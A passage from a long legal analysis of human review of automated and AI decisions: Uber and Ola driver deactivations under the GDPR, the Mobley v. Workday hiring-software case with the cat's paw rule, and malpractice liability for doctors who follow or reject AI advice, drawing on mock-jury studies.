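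Uber could also fairly object that a careful reviewer need not speak to the driver. If the records show that a driver used software to manipulate the app, calling the driver may add nothing and may reveal to other fraudsters what Uber can detect. The team's working in another country is not evidence of carelessness, because trip data look the same in Krakow as in London.

These points explain why Uber might not have called the drivers, but not why it had so little other evidence of review. Without revealing its detection rules, Uber could have described an anonymized case in which staff dismissed an alert, or stated how many alerts they dismissed in a year. Uber argued that explaining its anti-fraud processes would expose trade secrets, but the court found that it had not justified withholding everything.

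### An interview that never changes the result

Suppose Uber responds to the judgment by phoning every driver before closing an account. In one year it phones 1,000 drivers, logs each conversation and closes all 1,000 accounts.

These drivers would all lose if a court treated them like the interviewed driver in 2023. But that ruling only weakly supports the idea that any logged call is enough, because the driver had not disputed the interview and the court apparently did not have to decide whether a conversation that could not affect the outcome would count. According to BDK Advokati, human intervention has to come from someone who uses all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A caller who reads a script and closes the account would fail that test.

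Rubber-stamping is hard to prove from a 100% closure rate. If 3% of the alerts were wrong, 30 innocent drivers gave their side and persuaded nobody, which would be damning. But if every alert was right, even conscientious reviewers would have produced the same record. A court would have to examine the files to see whether anyone checked a driver's explanation, such as a closed bridge, and whether Uber had prepared the dismissal message before the call. A single ignored explanation that Uber could easily have verified would be better evidence of rubber-stamping than the closure rate.

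The SCHUFA judgment, eight months after the Uber ruling, gives drivers another argument. Under its "draws strongly" test, a fraud alert that Uber's staff always follow could itself be an automated decision, even if they telephone the driver first. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues from SCHUFA that an organisation can meet the AI Act's human oversight requirements and still make an automated decision under Article 22. It adds that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision. The Amsterdam court's approach reduces this obstacle for drivers by requiring the company to supply the proof.

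### Decisions that nobody reviewed at Ola

On the same day, the appeal court ruled against Ola Cabs, a rival of Uber. That case began when three drivers requested their data. In March 2021 the district court found that Ola's software automatically deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid, and ordered the company to explain the main criteria. Gellert and colleagues knew of no court in Europe that had previously recognised such a right to an explanation.

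The appeal court went further and ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions. According to Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, calculating a fraud probability score qualified in itself as automated decision-making. If he is right, the Amsterdam court anticipated part of the reasoning in SCHUFA.

### The order that Uber did not follow

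The appeal court had ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors its system considered and, in general terms, how much weight each carried. On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not done this for two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, and the sum would grow by €4,000 a day until it complied.

*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that Uber gave more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the logic of the software, and argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected this attempt to reopen the case. She also refused to cap the penalties, and wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to avoid revealing its business model.

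Under the appeal court's reading of the GDPR, a company that proves a human reviewed the decision does not have to explain its algorithm, so it has a strong reason to keep insisting that the review took place. But once a court has found that the decision was automated, describing the reviewers in more detail does not tell the driver why the software suspected fraud.

### Blocks that come before the review

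In the Amsterdam case, the parties argued about who had made the final decision. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber partly for what happens before that stage. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the authority found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and had temporarily or permanently blocked others for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

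In its defence, Uber said that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also denied that software had made any permanent decision about low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the temporary fraud blocks.

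Even if Uber is right about the permanent closures, a later review cannot undo a driver's loss of income. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions "first". Uber has a reasonable interest in stopping suspected fraud quickly, and waiting for a reviewer could leave passengers paying inflated fares. It could try to rely on the contract exception in Article 22, but it would have to provide the safeguards that the exception requires.

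In a class action now before the Dutch courts, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and choose who is offered each trip. It seeks compensation for drivers in seven countries, according to WIE International's summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. The companion Uber ruling of April 2023 gives the claim some support, because the appeal court found that automated pricing, taken as a whole, considerably affects drivers. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to show that one of the exceptions applies or change how it sets pay, because employees could not realistically review so many decisions one by one.

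## Job applicants screened by software: Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California because he believes its software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He did not sue any of the employers, whereas Uber's drivers sued the company whose staff had supposedly reviewed their cases. The court has to decide whether a company that scores or ranks applicants can be liable for discrimination when its customers formally decide whom to hire.

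### Rejected at 1:50 a.m.

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for jobs through Workday's platform, which employers use to receive and sort applications, and he says every application failed. He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. His CV listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his age and race. He alleges that Workday trained its tools on biased data, including data about employers' existing staff.

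Workday replies that it only supplies software and that employers decide whom to reject. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch the tool off or ignore it. Workday also says that its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics such as race.

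The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application, but it is weaker evidence that Workday's AI made the decision. The employer might have set its own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence, and the platform would have applied that rule at any hour.

In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be below one in 2,000 if the results were independent. But Mobley's applications had more in common than Workday's software. He presented much the same education and work history each time, and if one recruiter found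 it weak, others probably would too.

### The vendor as the employers' agent

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race, sex and other grounds), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid discrimination by employers, and each defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (12 July 2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation. He alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and was not just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

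The judge contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet program's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program took no part in choosing whom to hire.

The judge also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer unaware of this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not covered either, nobody would be liable, and the judge thought the word "agent" was meant to close this gap.

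The judge dismissed two other parts of the case. One failed because Workday did not find candidates for employers, and so was not an employment agency. The other failed because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. His disparate impact claims, which do not require intent, went ahead.

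In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) defends the agency theory but notes that an agent normally acts under the control of the party it represents, while an employer cannot inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs. Chang answers that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers keep that right because they can reconfigure the tools, override a result or end the contract.

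Workday's defence stresses how much its customers control, which partly supports this answer. But if employers set all the criteria, the software is no more an agent than a spreadsheet is. The plaintiffs have to show both that employers could overrule the tools and that they let the tools play a real part in choosing applicants. Evidence that recruiters could override a score but seldom did would help to show both.

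### The age discrimination collective

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join his age claim as a collective action, which people must opt into. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a low standard, close to plausibility, and left Workday free to challenge the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

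The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that it does not recommend or screen out anyone. The judge answered that a system can take part in a decision without rejecting people automatically, so an applicant with a "low" skills match could qualify as a member even if a recruiter made the final choice. The alleged injury is having to compete "on unequal footing", and she held that the main question, whether the system disadvantages people over forty, is common to all members regardless of how much weight each employer gave the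 results.

On this view, a recruiter who reads the whole file does not necessarily remove the injury, because the applicant still started with an unfairly low score. Careful review may matter more when the court considers damages. If a recruiter would have rejected an applicant anyway for lacking an essential qualification, the score did not change the outcome.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform during the period. The collective is smaller than that, because many of those employers had not switched on the AI features. More than 15,000 people have joined it.

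### The position at the end of 2026

In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. In March 2026 she held that the ADEA allows job applicants, not just employees, to claim disparate impact, as HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the opposite. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, before the case ends. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with the other two courts, the federal age claim will fail, but the race claim under Title VII does not depend on that question.

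On 22 June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under that law would rest on its own conduct as an agent, not on its customers' liability.

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify class actions as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

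The comparison would be strong evidence if it covered rejection rates, but it does not. Most applications fail anyway, so a tool could raise an older applicant's chance of rejection from 92% to 96% and both groups of employers would still mostly send rejections or nothing. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap. Workday says their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, whether they caused any of Mobley's rejections, or whether Workday was in fact any employer's agent. Courts also have not examined how carefully recruiters reviewed the scores.

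### The cat's paw rule

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) had already given US courts a rule for managers who trust a biased recommendation from a person. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. His supervisor, who resented his absences for military duty, gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that Staub said did not exist. Her boss, who was also hostile to his service, later told the head of human resources, Linda Buck, that Staub had violated the warning. Buck read his personnel file and fired him. When Staub complained that the supervisor had invented the allegation behind the warning, Buck did not ask the supervisor about it.

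Nobody claimed that Buck disliked reservists. Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire for it, and the cat burns its paws. An appeals court had ruled for the hospital because Buck had looked beyond what the supervisors told her, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

Under *Staub*, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of discriminatory hostility, intends the act to cause a dismissal or similar harm, and the act causes that harm. The causal link must be reasonably direct, but the final decision-maker's own judgment does not automatically break it. The statute in *Staub* protects members of the armed forces, and the Court called it "very similar to Title VII".

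The hospital argued that an independent investigation should protect an employer, but the Court refused to make that a general rule. An employer escapes liability if it proves that its investigation led to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased act. But the biased report can remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from it. Buck would at least have had to find out whether the supervisor's rule existed.

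Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but wanted to protect employers whose officials investigate reasonably. In his view, an official who rubber-stamps a recommendation has handed the decision to the person who made the recommendation.

Later rulings also depend on what the decision-maker checked. In a case against the US Postal Service, the Ninth Circuit held that a jury could doubt the independence of an official who interviewed no witnesses and relied on second-hand reports, according to The Employer Handbook's *Rubber-Stamped and Still Liable*. Another appeals court ruled for an employer that had told other managers to investigate and decide for themselves (Deschenaux, 2022, *No 'Cat's Paw' Liability if Decision-Makers Conducted Their Own Investigations*).

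### When the recommender has no motive

A ranking model has no hostility towards older people and no intent to harm them, so a claimant has to find a person who had both. Suppose a hiring manager who wants nobody over fifty secretly sets the software to rank older applicants last, and a recruiter trusts the ranking. *Staub* should apply, because the manager had the motive and the intent and used the software to carry them out.

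The rule fits less well if the manager spent years rejecting older applicants and a vendor then trained a model on those decisions. The model's bias would come from a prejudiced person, but the manager intended to reject those earlier applicants, not the people the software would score later. The Supreme Court said that even a foreseeable consequence is not enough. The rule would therefore not cover bias that the software learned without anyone planning it.

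The Court's reasoning about causation is easier to apply to software because it does not depend on the recommender's state of mind. Montgomery (2026) points out in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that reviewers see a system's recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. A recruiter who checks a "low" match by looking only at the skills the software extracted will miss any skill the software missed. Buck had the same problem when checking one hostile manager's accusation against a file containing another hostile manager's warning. A court could use this reasoning to hold that a score caused a rejection despite the recruiter's review, although that would extend *Staub* beyond its facts.

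### Disparate impact and federal policy

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of discriminatory motive. The claimant must show that a specific practice caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the ADEA, it can show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Neither defence depends on whether the recruiter was careful or honest.

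The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this kind of claim. According to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, supported the agency theory in Mobley's case in 2024. In January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed that April, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to treat enforcing it as a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, a separate part of the Civil Rights Act.

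As Chang notes, disparate impact remains in Title VII, so private claimants can still sue. But they now have to do so without the agency's help, and applicants rarely know whether software scored their applications.

### The 950 applicants nobody reviewed

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 600 under forty and 400 forty or older. Software ranks them all, and a recruiter sees only the top 50, of whom 40 are under forty and 10 are forty or older. She reads all 50 applications closely and invites 8 of the younger applicants and 2 of the older ones to interview.

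The reviewer's own decisions look fair because she invited 20% of each group. They also look independent because she turned down 40 of the 50 applicants the software recommended, an override rate of 80%. But she never saw the 950 applicants it rejected, so she could not override any of those rejections. If the software wrongly ranked a strong candidate 400th, reading the top 50 more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

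The disparity arose before the recruiter began reading. About 6.7% of younger applicants reached her, compared with 2.5% of older ones. If both groups had reached her at the same rate, she would have seen 20 older applicants instead of 10, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. An older applicant could identify the ranking and the cutoff as the practice that caused the disparity. The employer would then have to justify that practice, and the recruiter's careful reading would not help it.

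The cat's paw rule would probably not help that applicant unless somebody had designed the ranking to exclude older people. Suing the vendor as an agent would be more promising, but the vendor could answer that the employer chose to look at only 50 applications, even though the software's ranking determined which 50.

An employer could fairly reply that a recruiter without software might have read the first 50 applications and ignored the rest, since reading all 1,000 at three minutes each would take 50 hours. A good ranking may find better candidates than order of arrival does, and as rankings improve, fewer strong applicants will be among the 950 whose applications go unread. A more accurate ranking can still put older applicants at an unjustified disadvantage.

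The recruiter could also read 50 applications drawn at random from the 950, without seeing their ranks. If 95 of the 950 deserved an interview, she would almost certainly find at least one. If only 19 did, she would find none about a third of the time. The employer would therefore have to repeat the check over many vacancies to learn how often its software rejects people a recruiter would have interviewed.

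## Doctors who follow or reject an AI finding: malpractice law and mock-jury experiments

Injured patients often sue their doctors, whereas rejected applicants rarely sue the recruiter who trusted a bad ranking. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, so a patient, unlike Porcha Woodruff, does not have to prove recklessness. A doctor can therefore be liable for carelessly trusting a wrong AI finding or carelessly dismissing a correct one.

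### Custom as the measure of care

US courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do. A physician must "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other physicians (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Each side usually calls medical experts to say what normal practice is, and the jury decides whom to believe. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which allows a jury to find that the normal practice was itself careless.

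English law also starts from professional opinion. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because nobody had given him relaxant drugs or held him down. He lost his claim because a responsible body of doctors accepted that way of giving the treatment. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a consensus if new research or technology has made it outdated (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). In Germany, the court usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

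Under any of these tests, an AI tool's accuracy does not determine whether the doctor was negligent. If competent radiologists recheck areas the software flags, a radiologist who dismisses a flag without rechecking has probably been careless, even if the software is often wrong.

### The few cases so far

Courts have seldom had to apply these tests to AI. AI appeared so rarely in legal decisions that Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford analysed more than 800 injury cases involving either AI or conventional software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford Medicine. Most malpractice claims settle out of public view, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. New technology also takes time to reach the courts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review article, cites figures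 from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuits came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

In an early New Jersey case, a husband sued a doctor and a software company after his wife, Mrs Skounakis, died of a blocked coronary artery. The doctor had prescribed her an unusual combination of two drugs for weight loss, which the company's software had reportedly endorsed. Weiss (2018) reports in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* that the Superior Court found the plaintiffs' expert witness unqualified. Plaintiffs normally need an expert to prove the standard of care, so a dispute over the expert's qualifications can arise before anyone considers whether the doctor should have trusted the software.

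The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) came closer to the question. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic to find out whether he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. Its software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" using protocols developed by a University of Minnesota doctor, and no independent doctor checked the report before it went back to the clinic.

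The report put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner told Sampson, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. The trial judge ruled for all of them without a trial. The Supreme Court revived the negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors only because they had never asked for summary judgment on it. The court therefore did not decide whether the doctors could reasonably rely on a "normal" result.

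HeartWise won on the negligence claim because the doctors were responsible for interpreting the tests and deciding whether to refer Sampson to a heart specialist. His widow had also neither alleged nor shown that HeartWise had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. Her fraud claim over the company's advertising went ahead because there was evidence that Sampson had relied on its website.

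HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes the negligence ruling to the software licence, which left final decisions about patients to the clinic. The licence was important, but the court also treated the accuracy of the protocols as HeartWise's responsibility. A patient who can prove that a developer set the wrong threshold for "normal" may therefore succeed where Sampson's widow failed.

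Her cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using the program on Sampson at all, because the program was designed for people in their fifties. If a jury agrees, the doctors made their mistake before they read the report. Checking the report carefully would not have corrected that mistake, since every figure could have been accurate.

### Eight combinations of advice and response

Because there is so little case law, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works out how existing US law would probably treat a doctor who receives AI advice. Its matrix combines three facts: whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

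| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient harmed? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Yes |
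| Non-standard care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both she gave non-standard care that harmed the patient. A doctor who gives standard care is never liable, whatever the AI recommends.

This can discourage doctors from following better advice. Suppose an AI tool recommends an unusual drug dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them, while the standard dose would be right for the other 10. A doctor who always follows the tool harms 10 patients and is liable to all of them, while a doctor who always gives the standard dose harms 90 and is liable to none. MedTech Dive reports that the professors worry doctors may use AI only to confirm decisions they have already made, which would waste the advice in the cases where it could help most.

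The matrix simplifies the law by assuming that each patient has one standard treatment. Under *Bolam*, a doctor can follow a minority practice if a responsible body of colleagues accepts it. The standard also changes, and the professors expected that AI might eventually become part of it. A doctor could then have to justify refusing a dose that would expose her to liability if she gave it today.

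### What mock jurors thought of the doctor

Tobia and colleagues tested the matrix on potential jurors in March 2020. They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and excluded about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. The results held when they included everyone.

Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and that choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

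Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included the physicians because medical experts strongly influence German malpractice cases. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
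|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups considered it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, as the matrix predicts. The results differ from the matrix in the last two rows. The first US group rated the doctor slightly lower for rejecting the 4,500 mg dose than for giving it, and the later groups showed no significant difference. If jurors cared only about standard care, they should have rated her much higher for rejecting it. Following the AI seems to have made up for departing from standard care.

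A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has less reason to ignore unusual AI advice than the matrix suggests. But she has a strong reason to accept conventional advice, even when she suspects it is wrong for her patient.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the studies recruited and screened participants differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Average ratings also can't be converted into a chance of losing at trial. For example, a doctor with an average rating of 4.74 is above the midpoint of the scale, but some jurors in that group must have thought her unreasonable.

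### Radiologists who miss what the software found

A team led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University asked mock jurors for a verdict instead of a rating. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each story. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either missed the problem too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

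In the brain case, just over 56% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Disagreement with the AI therefore seems to hurt the radiologist's defence more than agreement helps it.

Telling jurors the AI's error rates changed their verdicts. Some learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it calls normal that are actually abnormal. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, only a third of these jurors sided with the patient. They may have reasoned that if the AI rarely misses anything, a bleed it missed was hard to detect. Bernstein says knowing the error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI.

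That sympathy can be justified. Berz gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer, the test flags 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 healthy women, so roughly nine out of ten flags are false alarms. If AI software performed the same way, a radiologist would be right to dismiss most of its flags. But a patient sues only when the radiologist has dismissed a correct flag, and a jury that does not know the error rate may think the radiologist ignored near-certain proof.

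Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "this will be used against you". In the example above, a cautious radiologist would send all 98 flagged women for more tests, including the 89 who are healthy. The healthy women would go through anxiety and discomfort, and somebody would have to pay for their tests.

The team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how people judge her. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version she read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Among participants told about one reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) said she had failed in her duty of care, compared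 with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told about two.

The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the jurors must have been judging how the radiologist worked. They may have given her credit for forming her own opinion first. The Amsterdam court similarly gave Uber credit for interviewing a driver before closing the account. But the experiment changed both when the radiologist read the scan and how many times she read it, so it cannot show which change impressed the jurors. A hospital that adopted the method would have to pay for the additional time, and the study did not test whether the second reading catches more bleeds.

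### From a vignette to a courtroom

The vignettes, or short stories, used in these experiments leave out much of a malpractice trial. Participants in the chemotherapy studies knew which dose was standard, but at trial experts might argue about that for days. Participants also knew that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real patient has to prove. They answered alone and in minutes, while jurors hear witnesses and then have to agree with one another.

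Real trials may also be harder on radiologists because jurors can see a tumour for themselves once a lawyer has pointed to it on a scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* warns that they may then find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. An AI system's mark on the image could have the same effect. But the doctor's lawyer can call an expert to explain false alarms, which most of the mock jurors never heard about.

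Tacconelli and colleagues also note that in all their stories, the patient has already been harmed. A doctor deciding whether to follow the AI has to consider how likely each choice is to cause harm. If she is confident that the AI is wrong, rejecting its advice may be both the best treatment and the best way to avoid a lawsuit. The experiments are better evidence of how people react to a single fact, such as an AI flag, than of how many doctors would lose in court.

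### If the machine outperforms the average doctor

Lawyers disagree about whether a doctor must defer to an AI system that is more accurate than most doctors. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once a machine is "demonstrably superior", malpractice law will require its use in some areas of diagnosis. They worried about this prospect and warned in their subtitle of "tort-induced over-reliance on machine learning".

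The best-known precedent for such a duty is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US appeals court ruling about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that even "universal disregard" of an essential precaution does not excuse leaving it out.

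US courts have usually deferred more to custom in medicine than in shipping, with some exceptions. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court quoted Hand when it found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under forty. English judges can reach a similar result through *Bolitho*. In a policy brief on Mello and Guha's work, Stanford HAI (2024) suggests that failing to adopt new tools could eventually count as harmful.

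Considerable evidence already supports using AI in diagnosis. Berz cites an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written test cases, in which groups of AI models beat 85% of doctors. Groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

*The T.J. Hooper* supports a duty to have the device more clearly than a duty to follow its warnings. A captain with a radio still had to decide how to respond to the forecast. Sailing despite a storm warning might have been justified, but only for a good reason.

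Berz argues that an AI tool's greater average accuracy is not enough to create a duty to use it or to follow its recommendations. Doctors should have to use a tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data and limits. Once those conditions are met, a doctor who does not use the tool should have to give a reason beyond "mere unease". A doctor should have to follow a particular recommendation only if they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made it.

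One of her reasons is that a tool can do well in tests but badly in a hospital. She cites a study in which models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A tool can also improve the average result while doing worse for patients who are rare in its training data, such as members of ethnic minorities. These are good reasons to demand evidence of how the tool performs on the kind of patient being treated.

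Another of her arguments is less convincing. She says that a tool may beat the average doctor but not the one being sued, so a claimant would have to show that it beats the defendant. But negligence law, as she explains, holds everyone to a common standard so that courts do not have to measure each person's ability. Although an exceptional radiologist may have good grounds to trust their own reading of a scan, an average one should not escape a duty just because nobody has measured them against the software.

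Berz's demand for an understandable reason is also debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that the drugs are effective. Berz replies that drug regulation gives doctors an assurance that AI approval does not yet provide, but that is a reason to run better trials of AI. A doctor would have a strong reason to follow an unexplained warning if a large trial showed that doing so saved the lives of similar patients.

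Knowing an AI's average accuracy also does little to help a doctor decide what to do when she disagrees with it. Suppose the AI misreads 5 of every 100 scans, and the doctor overrides it on 6 of the 100. If she is right about 4 of the 6 and wrong about 2, errors fall from 5 to 3. If she is right about 2 and wrong about 4, they rise to 7. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, but she should defer to it only in the second. A hospital could find out which case applies by recording disagreements and checking what happened to the patients.

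### Liability for following the advice

Berz does not think NICE's endorsement would protect a doctor who followed a tool blindly. Relying on an endorsed tool would normally be reasonable, but less so if the doctor used it outside its intended scope, as the expert in *Sampson* said the clinic had done. If an AI system finds no brain tumour but the patient's symptoms suggest one, the doctor may have to order conventional tests, and relying on the software's negative result is harder to excuse when the possible illness is more serious.

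The outcome of such a case could depend on records. English courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it should have kept. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence about the noise. Berz suggests that courts could treat a hospital the same way if it did not record what the AI recommended and how the doctor responded. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but a malpractice claim can easily come later.

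### US health regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the exemption would not cover the radiology tools in the mock-jury studies.

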